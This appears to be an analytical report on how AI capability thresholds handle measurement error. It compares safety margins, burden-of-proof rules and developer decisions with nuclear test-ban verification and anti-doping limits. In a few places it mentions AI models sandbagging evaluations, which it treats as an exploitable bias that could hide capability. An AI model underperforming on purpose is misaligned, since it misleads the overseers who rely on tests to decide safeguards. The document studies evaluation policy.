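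In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and cover significant but less severe risks. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. A tracked level marks a danger that itself calls for proportionate safeguards, unlike an alert threshold, which warns of a danger ahead. It can still provide a partial safety margin, because a model that Google has recognised as reaching the tracked level will have some protection even if Google misses its crossing of the critical one. A strong bias could hide both crossings, however, because similar tests may underestimate the model at each level.

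The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the new levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters for safety margins because Google sets the alert threshold and also decides, after an alert, whether to move it.

### An "appropriate" margin in European rules

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, commits the companies that sign it to defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. Under Measure 4.1, they must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account:

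- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- limits of the assessment, such as under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the chance that safeguards fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them

The first two items cover later gains and bias. The third covers safeguards, which the score model leaves out because it describes only whether a model triggers the rule. Random error isn't among the examples, but it is also one of the uncertainties of an assessment. The chapter gives no number for any of these, so two companies with the same test results could defend very different cutoffs as appropriate.

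Past accuracy is the most useful item on the list because it would let a developer replace an assumed bias with an observed one. When better elicitation raises an old model's score, the developer learns how much the first test underestimated the model. Anthropic has one rough record of this, from when better prompts raised Claude Mythos Preview's SHADE-Arena score. With a dozen records from the same kind of test, a developer could estimate the average shortfall and how much it varies. That estimate would still be too low if the later tests also underestimated the models.

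A signatory must explain its margins to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The public will often see less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions (CSET, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define it beforehand, so that they can't adjust it just before a release. Measure 4.1 doesn't expressly require them to fix the size of the margin at the same time. A company could keep its tiers unchanged and still shrink the margin after seeing a model's results, although it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

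### Moving the threshold itself

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping thresholds well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to that level, especially for models whose weights a developer plans to publish. More generally, they would set thresholds where a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe, and they define "substantial" as more than detectable. They also advise against counting on safeguards when setting some of these thresholds, because people can bypass or remove nearly all safeguards.

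"Halfway" gives different amounts of protection on different scales. If experts are at 60 in the running example, halfway is 30, which is below even the cutoff that covers all three sources of error. If the expert level is a time horizon of 40 hours, halfway is 20 hours, and models whose horizon doubles every 3.6 months would go from there to expert level in 3.6 months. The recommendation is more useful as a reminder to leave a large margin than as a formula.

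Raman and colleagues also suggest that developers might check whether the upper end of a confidence interval, not just the average result, is below the threshold. In the running example, doing this at 95% confidence is equivalent to using the cutoff of 51.8, which allows for random error but not for bias.

Lowering both the threshold and the cutoff can also correct for the same error twice. Suppose a committee moves the threshold from 60 to 30 because tests are unreliable, and the evaluators then subtract another 16.2 points for the same reason. The cutoff is now 13.8, though nobody decided it should be that low. A policy can avoid this by stating the reason for each reduction.

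### The cost of a wide margin

One objection to wide margins is that people stop taking a red line seriously if it mostly stops harmless models. Suppose a developer tests ten models over a few years, nine of them at 50 and one at 65. With a cutoff of 43.8, the developer will almost certainly catch the dangerous one but should also expect about three false alarms. Staff who have seen several false alarms may well look for reasons to dismiss the next alarm, and the developer may raise the cutoff to get fewer false alarms.

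Policy changes give this some indirect support. In 2024 Anthropic complained that tests fixed in advance could be overly conservative. In 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. It had hoped that capability thresholds would give the industry clear points at which to act together, but several times its models seemed to approach a threshold and it was unclear whether they had crossed it. Neither complaint shows that false alarms made anyone ignore a real danger. The ambiguity also comes from the tests, not the margin. With a narrower margin, Anthropic would have treated more of the doubtful models as safe without knowing any more about them.

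The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. If it triggers stronger safeguards that the developer's next models will need anyway, the developer has mostly just adopted them early. This is one reason to attach lighter consequences to a lower line, as Google does with its tracked levels. Anthropic similarly suggests that, for its automated research threshold, earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. A developer can then set a wide margin at the lower line and reserve the most demanding measures for when the evidence is stronger.

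Better tests help more than a different cutoff does. If the developer halved the random error to 2.5 points, it could raise the cutoff to 47.9 and keep the 5% miss rate at the threshold. False alarms at 50 would fall from 36% to about 1%. Reducing uncertainty about the bias would also reduce false alarms, but reducing a bias that the developer already knows exactly would not. A wide margin therefore gives developers a reason to pay for better measurement, but also to claim that their elicitation is better than it is, since a smaller assumed bias raises the cutoff and so lets more models pass.

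The objection is harder to answer when the rule is an absolute ban, because the rule has no lighter consequence. With a cutoff of 43.8 and a bias of 8, half of all models with a true capability of 51.8 would trigger the rule. A ban written for models at 60 would in practice start blocking models at around 50, and a harmless model blocked there would stay banned until someone produced a better test.

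## Confidence levels and the burden of proof

How long a harmless model stays blocked for lack of a better test depends on the burden of proof. Two policies with the same threshold of 60 and the same 95% confidence requirement can treat the same score in opposite ways. A *proof-of-danger rule* triggers only if the evidence shows that a model is at or beyond the threshold, much as a criminal court convicts only on proof of guilt. A *proof-of-safety rule* triggers unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold.

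### One score, two outcomes

Suppose the random error σ is 5 points and the test has no bias. At 95% one-sided confidence, which allows for error in only one direction, each rule puts its cutoff 1.645σ from the threshold, but on opposite sides:

proof of danger: *c* = 60 + 8.2 = 68.2
proof of safety: *c* = 60 − 8.2 = 51.8

Any score between the two cutoffs, such as 54, proves neither danger nor safety, so it triggers only the proof-of-safety rule. If σ is 10, the cutoffs move out to 76.4 and 43.6, and the range between them doubles to about 33 points. The table gives the probability of a trigger under each rule.

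| True capability | Proof of danger, σ = 5 | Proof of danger, σ = 10 | Proof of safety, σ = 5 | Proof of safety, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 36% | 74% |
| 55 | 0.4% | 2% | 74% | 87% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 65 | 26% | 13% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 70 | 64% | 26% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A poor test therefore makes release more likely under a proof-of-danger rule and restriction more likely under a proof-of-safety rule. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for the effect of AI on novices' success included both no effect and a doubling. If the cutoff were a doubling, that result would lead to restriction under a proof-of-safety rule but not under a proof-of-danger rule.

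Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99% moves the proof-of-danger cutoff to 71.6, which makes that rule more permissive, and the proof-of-safety cutoff to 48.4, which makes that rule stricter. A company that promises to act on "high confidence" has therefore committed to very little unless it says whether it must be confident that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

The burden of proof also affects how hard a company will try to test well. Under a proof-of-danger rule, a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a poor test. If the model is at 70, for example, doubling σ cuts the chance of a trigger from 64% to 26%. A proof-of-safety rule gives the same developer a reason to measure better, because uncertainty makes it harder to show that the model is safe. A wide safety margin creates the same incentive.

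The developer still wants to pass, though, and there are easier ways to do that than measuring well. A model exactly at the threshold passes a proof-of-safety test 5% of the time by luck. Running ten independent tests and reporting only the lowest score raises that chance to 40%. An unnoticed 8-point bias from careless elicitation raises it even more, from 5% to 48%. Someone other than the developer would have to fix the number of tests beforehand and check the elicitation.

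### What 95% confidence means

A confidence level describes how often a method goes wrong. If evaluators tested many models whose true capability was exactly at the threshold of 60, about 5% would score below 51.8, and the proof-of-safety rule would wrongly clear them. It would clear more capable models less often. People often misread 95% as the probability that a model with a passing score is safe.

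The probability that a passing model is safe depends on the test and its confidence level, but also on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. Suppose a developer tests 100 models that are all exactly at 60. About five will pass at 95% confidence, and none of those five is below the threshold. Now suppose all 100 are at 40. With the same test and confidence level, nearly all will pass, and every one is below the threshold.

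The confidence level also covers only the errors included in the calculation. In its September system card, Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic has no threshold on this index, but if it had one at 165, this result would not establish whether the model was above or below it. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the index measures the ability to automate AI research, which is the ability the threshold would concern.

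### How developers have decided

Developers seldom give a confidence level for a threshold decision, so outsiders have to infer the burden of proof from the decision's wording. These are some of the main decisions since 2025.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Undetermined; stronger safeguards anyway |
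| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not crossed |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out; confirmed in September |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not crossed; extra safeguards anyway |
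| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology and chemistry | Not reached |

Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 followed a written proof-of-safety rule. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy at the time required these stronger protections both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it writes in a longer report that Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3.

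Precaution imposed a fairly small burden in this case. Anthropic had been preparing the protections since Sonnet 3.7, and the new filters required only moderate extra computation and targeted a narrow class of weapons-related exchanges. The company also kept the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI reached a similar result two months later without such a rule. Its Preparedness Framework forbids deploying a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but that wording does not specify who must prove that a model has reached it. According to the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, which carries out tasks using tools such as a command line, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the High safeguards as a precaution.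 Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The system card for *GPT-5* repeats the decision in almost the same words.

More than a year later, OpenAI was still classifying its models as High as a precaution. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model's scores on four biology tests with cutoffs based on expert scores. The adjusted scores count the model's refusals as correct answers.

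| Test | Cutoff | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes only the verdict on tacit knowledge, raising the number of tests above the cutoff from two to three. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and the one on unpublished protocols no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Without those two, one test is above its cutoff and one is below. This is thin evidence that Astra has the capability, but it is enough to find that nobody has shown the capability is absent. OpenAI adds that laboratory trials may still change the classification.

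For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI accepted much less proof. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests, three of them new, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. OpenAI says the cutoffs for most of these tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A strict proof-of-safety rule would have required OpenAI to show that better elicitation couldn't raise Astra's scores to the cutoffs. On one test, Astra scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600.

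In that test, from Dyno Therapeutics, a model predicts which modified viral shells will assemble properly. Anthropic also uses a version of it, but its threshold for notable capability is beating a public protein model. That public model scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would easily pass a threshold like Anthropic's. The two thresholds don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ and Anthropic treats its threshold as an early indicator. But the comparison shows how much a "below the cutoff" result depends on what the cutoff is for.

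In cybersecurity, OpenAI applied the proof-of-safety rule at the Critical level as well. On 18 August, it wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". That possibility was enough to require its strictest controls. OpenAI was more cautious here than in biology, probably because Astra's cyber results were so strong that clearing the models would have been hard to defend. The consequences of a false alarm can't explain the difference, since a Critical finding in either field requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

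Companies can therefore change the burden of proof from one threshold to the next, and OpenAI's published rules don't prevent this. When OpenAI (2026) explained in May how it would comply with California and EU law, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The rewrite of the framework, announced in August, would be a good occasion to specify the burden of proof.

### From a verdict to an overall assessment

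Anthropic has moved away from asking only whether a model has crossed a line, partly because some tests can no longer show that a model is below the line. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described a set of automated AI research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, and Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1. A strict proof-of-safety rule based on them would now trigger for every new model.

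Anthropic relies instead on its own staff's experience. The threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Staff who used Mythos 5.1 every day did not find it close to replacing them, and the company has not observed a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than a demonstration that no such acceleration has occurred. Anthropic says it is less confident than in earlier reports, partly because it sees early signs of possible acceleration.

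Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports now assess all its models together with their safeguards. Where the safeguards already keep a risk low, the company says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. An overall assessment can show changes that a verdict on the threshold would hide, such as two increases in risk ratings that involved no new threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the findings on Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating for Mythos 5.1 is low but still not negligible. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

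The drawback is that it becomes harder to tell what Anthropic has found. In one system card, it judges that Mythos 5.1 "has" the capability for known weapons, explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having it, and concludes from the tests that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. These three claims differ, but the safeguards are the same under all of them, which is presumably why Anthropic didn't need to choose. On harmful manipulation, Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A version of the model without refusal training scored in the range associated with the threshold, but the test used simulated people and seemed to have reached its limit. An inconclusive result would trigger a rule that requires proof of safety, but not one that requires proof of danger.

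Thresholds can also change between verdicts. For Mythos Preview, the novel-weapons threshold concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By September, Anthropic was asking whether a model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Because these definitions differ, two findings of "not crossed" can't be treated as repeated measurements against the same threshold.

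The finding on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons took the most judgement. Several results suggested danger. On an RNA sequence design test, the model outperformed at least three-quarters of 57 human participants, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best of them. In a 16-hour exercise, biologists paired with AI experts planned how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model.

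Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Expert testers found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans until challenged, sometimes misreported published findings and presented guesses as firm figures. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

On this evidence, the model seems more likely than not to be below the threshold, but a rule requiring proof of safety at 95% confidence would require much stronger evidence. The panel was small, and its members disagreed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. The RNA test allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), so a larger budget might have raised the scores. The testers also used a version without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects its weaknesses were somewhat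 worse than the released model's. This would make the tests more likely to miss a crossed threshold, and Anthropic says it modestly reduces its confidence.

### Does a very high threshold favour "not crossed"?

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds like this one favor the verdict that a model hasn't crossed them, even when everyone acts in good faith. No company can ethically test whether its model enables a complete biological attack, so all the evidence concerns substitutes for parts of the process. Evaluators need evidence about the whole process to find that a model has crossed the line, but they can find that it hasn't by pointing to one part that is missing or uncertain. They can therefore always judge evidence from substitutes to be suggestive but insufficient.

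The "all" rule, which counts a model as dangerous only if every test shows enough capability, has a high rate of misses. Suppose a weapons project has six stages, and a truly dangerous model has a 90% chance of showing enough capability on the test for each. If the results are independent, it does so on all six only 53% of the time. Evaluators who require all six would miss it 47% of the time, even though each test alone misses it only 10% of the time.

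The requirement does have some merit, however. A weapons project fails if one essential stage fails, so a missing stage can be good evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone else could supply the stage. If a model lacks only some strategic judgement, a well-funded team might already have it or hire someone who does. If the missing stage needs one of the few specialists in the world, the gap protects people. Anthropic's current definition is meant to isolate the second kind of gap, but the weaknesses Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include both kinds. A competent team could correct poor planning, but would find it much harder to supply original ideas.

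Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, restricting access to sensitive biological research, even though it had found that neither crossed the threshold. The essay acknowledges this obvious objection but points out, rightly, it seems, that the company acted at its own discretion, with no trigger it had committed to beforehand. The safeguards meant that the biased verdict did little harm in these cases, but they don't show that the verdict was unbiased. Because they were voluntary, Anthropic could also drop them without breaking its rule.

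The safeguards also imply an unwritten cutoff. Anthropic did not extend the same restrictions to Opus 5, which it considers weaker, so the evidence became strong enough to act on somewhere between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, at a level of capability below the official threshold. The essay in effect proposes writing such a cutoff down. It would keep the high thresholds as red lines and add lower warning levels tied to things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often they have to correct it. Evidence about part of the process would then count towards a trigger, and the company would have to justify not acting. The essay leaves the actual levels to experts. Setting them is the hard part, because levels low enough to catch a dangerous model early would also catch many harmless ones.

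### Can anyone score a precautionary trigger?

OpenAI's decision on Astra's cyber capability is the best case for saying yes. On 7 August, OpenAI acted on results it described as preliminary, and there was a real chance that further tests would show a false alarm. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI both raised the alarm and confirmed it, but Astra's working attacks on a browser and an operating system are hard to explain if the alarm was false.

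Biology has produced nothing comparable. More than fifteen months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI has kept its classification precautionary from ChatGPT Agent to Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tests models for developers, writes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, which explains part of the difference.

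The precaution also makes it harder to learn whether it was needed. If nobody misuses a model that has strong safeguards, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to run an expensive trial to find out which. By the time anyone could run one, a more capable model has usually replaced the old one. Nobody is likely to find out whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards, although the answer would help to estimate how often such precautions are false alarms.

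The company's exact claim also matters. "We cannot rule it out" may be a correct judgement on the evidence available, even if the model later proves harmless. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent as good practice in the absence of definitive evidence. But because "we cannot rule it out" is consistent with every outcome, it can't be scored one case at a time. A company could say it of every model without ever being wrong, and its warnings would then be uninformative.

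A developer could make the claim testable by publishing a probability with each decision, such as a 40% chance that the model is beyond the threshold. Over many decisions, about 40% of the models with that rating should turn out to be beyond it. Checking this would require establishing whether models were actually beyond the threshold for at least a fair sample, including some that the developer had cleared, because otherwise misses would stay hidden. Developers could start collecting these results now in cybersecurity, but in biology they would first have to run large laboratory trials on models they have already decided to restrict.

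## How nuclear and anti-doping limits handle measurement error

AI companies have had capability thresholds only since 2023, and outsiders can rarely check whether a model was correctly judged to be above or below one. Strict nuclear and anti-doping limits have a longer record, and their enforcers also rely on measurements that can be wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. Most other countries have promised not to divert any nuclear material to weapons, and athletes must keep certain drugs below a set concentration.

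### A treaty limit with room for accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It forbids underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was a political choice. *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set out an American position that the limit must be at least 100 kilotons. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the figure to the two countries' leaders.

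Weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to stay within the limit may exceed it. Kissinger's memorandum accepted up to two slight, unintended breaches a year. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history of the agreement, the Soviet side also raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes". The two governments agreed that one or two such breaches a year would not count as a violation, though they would still be a cause for concern and either country could ask for consultations.

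Nobody put a number on "slight". Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, called the understanding "too loose" and wanted the Soviets to commit formally to tighter criteria. The White House did not tighten it. Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, wrote that the American negotiator should not commit the country to any permissible size of breach, and confirmed that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. If design errors are equally likely in either direction, half of all devices designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed it. A country that fired four such devices a year would have three or more breaches, more than the understanding allowed, in 31% of years.

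The US administration published the understanding in July 1976, when it sent the treaty to the Senate. Both governments therefore openly tolerated a few accidental breaches without calling them violations. The United States added that it would review each breach for signs of a wider attempt to exceed the limit. An AI developer has a similar problem when a training run produces a more capable model than planned. But the treaty's allowance covered only errors in predicting the yield of one's own bomb, not errors in estimating the yield of the other side's.

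### What an uncertainty factor of two means

Each country estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves the explosions produced. Seismologists express the error in these estimates as an uncertainty factor *F*, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. In 95 cases out of 100, the true yield lies between the estimate divided by *F* and the estimate multiplied by *F*. If *F* is 2, an estimate of 150 kilotons gives a range from 75 to 300 kilotons.

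The error is a ratio, so the familiar bell curve applies to the logarithm of the yield. For a true yield *Y* and a cutoff *c*, with no bias,

P(estimate above *c*) = Φ(1.96 × ln(*Y*/*c*) / ln *F*)

This is the same S-shaped curve as for an AI capability score, but on a scale of multiples.

An explosion of 300 kilotons, twice the 150-kiloton limit, has under a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. The chance that three such explosions would all measure that low is roughly 1 in 64,000, if the errors are independent. In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The Office of Technology Assessment calls this misleading because it suggests that the Soviets could test at twice the limit and expect to get away with it.

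The report compares accusing another country of a violation to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police don't ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7. By that standard, it would take an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. The table shows how often an estimate would exceed 185 kilotons.

| True yield | *F* = 2 | *F* = 1.5 | *F* = 1.3 |
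|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (legal) | 28% | 16% | 6% |
| 185 kt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 225 kt | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| 300 kt | 91% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The cutoff is above the limit, so this is a proof-of-danger rule, but a country still couldn't safely cheat by testing at 185 kilotons. Its measured yield would exceed the cutoff half the time, and a series of such tests would almost certainly expose it. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that a cheater can't exploit random error, because nobody can predict its direction. A cheater can exploit systematic error, but only if it makes explosions look smaller than they are and the cheater knows this.

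That distinction carries over to AI, where weak elicitation and sandbagging both produce a bias of the exploitable kind.

### The dispute over Soviet tests

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The seismic evidence was weaker than that phrase suggests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When seismologists applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. A country that tests right up to a limit should expect some estimates to exceed it. If a country fired 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons and the estimates had an uncertainty factor of 2, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more.

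The larger dispute was about bias. Seismologists had calibrated the relation between wave size and yield for the American test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly, so the same explosion there produces waves through the Earth's interior with about twice the amplitude. Without a correction, analysts would overestimate Soviet yields and accuse the Soviets of testing far above the limit when they were not.

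The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argues that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons compliant on paper. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argues instead that analysts who neglected the geology had made false accusations.

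The critics had reason to be suspicious of a correction that was introduced after the awkward data and removed the problem. But evidence that didn't come from the disputed explosions also supported it. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity indicated unusually hot rock under the western United States. Several government-supported panels of seismologists reviewed such evidence and repeatedly recommended a larger correction.

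The choice of method still mattered for individual tests. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986, using a correction near the middle of the plausible range. From waves through the Earth's interior alone, they estimated the test of 27 December 1981 at 176 kilotons. Adding surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, lowered the estimate to 161. The six tests averaged 153 kilotons by the first method and 150 with surface waves included where available. An analyst looking for a violation could find one in the December test, but the six tests together suggest that the Soviet Union was testing at the limit.

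One remaining reason for suspicion was that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty. If the earlier tests had already been at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones must have exceeded it, but the earlier tests may have been smaller. Some analysts suggested that the Soviets had moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from another site, Novaya Zemlya. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted statistical studies that found the record as a whole consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

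A direct check came in September 1988, when the two countries jointly measured an explosion in Kazakhstan. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. Sykes had already argued that the Soviets were complying, so it matters that the on-site figures were independent. One explosion can't establish the yields of 200 others, and the seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of about 1.6 at 95% confidence, so some of the close agreement was luck. Still, such close agreement would have been surprising if the correction had been badly wrong.

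### Who decided how much error was acceptable

The treaty set no permitted error rate for the seismic estimates. The 95% was a convention among seismologists, and American officials and senators argued in public about how much accuracy was enough. In 1974 the US government considered a factor of 2 adequate. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its preferred method, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people believed the standard had become 1.3 only because CORRTEX could meet it. At a calibrated site, seismic methods could have reached about the same accuracy without a permanent foreign presence.

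The episode gives reason to doubt that experts will settle what counts as an adequate AI evaluation. The nuclear test limit stayed at 150 kilotons throughout, but the required accuracy changed with the instrument the administration favoured. The report advises governments to decide first how much protection they need against violations, and then to judge the instruments by whether they provide it.

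Better measurement eventually allowed a settlement without either side having to move the limit or accept more breaches. In June 1990 the two countries agreed on new rules for on-site yield measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those planned above 35. The Senate consented to ratification unanimously that September, as van der Vink and Paine recount.

### A total ban with a planned detection rate

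Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists detecting "any diversion" of declared nuclear material among the agency's objectives. Inspectors can't account for every gram, so they plan around a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. They also plan for a certain probability of detecting the loss of that amount and for a false-alarm rate.

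Suppose inspectors compare the amount of material they measure with the amount recorded in the plant's books, and want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the measurement error follows a bell curve, they can meet both goals only if one significant quantity is at least 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.9, standard deviations of that error. At that minimum, they would detect the loss of half a significant quantity 43% of the time and the loss of a quarter 18% of the time.

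Missing material is harder to detect at a large plant because a small percentage error in a large stock is many kilograms. If the measurement error doubles, the chance of detecting the loss of a full significant quantity falls from 90% to 43%. Inspectors could keep it at 90%, but they would raise a false alarm 43% of the time. They would do better to measure more precisely or add another kind of check, such as cameras and seals.

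None of these numbers allows a country to divert a quarter of a significant quantity, because the agency's definition of diversion has no minimum amount. The safeguards rules exempt some small amounts, such as gram quantities used as sensors in instruments, but the country has to request the exemption. The drafters wrote exemptions for what they wanted to allow, and the detection rate is not one of them. It determines how much inspection the agency does. Planning for less than certain detection may still mean accepting some risk, but that is a separate question.

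The agency's secretariat sets the inspection objectives and writes an approach for each country, including how often and how intensively to inspect. The agency has published a glossary of its terms since 1980, though it has no legal force. The detailed approach for each country is an internal document, which presumably makes it harder to plan a diversion just too small for inspectors to notice. Similar secrecy might stop an AI model from sandbagging, but outsiders couldn't then judge whether the cutoff was reasonable.

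Nuclear inspectors treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. A broken seal may mean that someone removed material or that someone damaged the seal by accident, so inspectors measure the material again. This follow-up check lets them tolerate a moderate number of false alarms.

The agency's worst failure was one its statistics didn't cover. Its inspections had concentrated on material that countries declared, but some countries that had accepted full safeguards turned out to have undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. A high chance of detecting losses from a declared plant didn't help the agency find a secret one. It responded in the 1990s by looking at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives it wider access. AI tests could similarly miss a route to harm that nobody foresaw when writing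 them.

For countries with the wider agreement, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use if a full evaluation has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This conclusion, the agency's most reassuring, still depends on how likely the evaluation was to find such signs if they existed. The same is true when an AI company finds that a model has not crossed a threshold.

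### A limit that protects the accused

Under *Article R232-43 of the French Sports Code*, as translated by French Business Law, any quantity of a prohibited substance in a sample is a violation unless the substance has a *decision limit*. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets these limits for certain substances that it prohibits only above a threshold. Each decision limit is higher than the threshold, and the gap is a guard band that protects athletes from false findings caused by measurement error.

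Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the measurement has a standard uncertainty of 10. To keep the chance of a false finding at 5% for an athlete exactly at the threshold, the decision limit must be 116.4. WADA also rounds in the athlete's favour. According to a note on WADA's 2019 rules, quoted in Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, the limits "have been rounded up to the second significant figure". In this example, rounding would raise the limit to 120 and lower the chance of a false finding to 2.3%.

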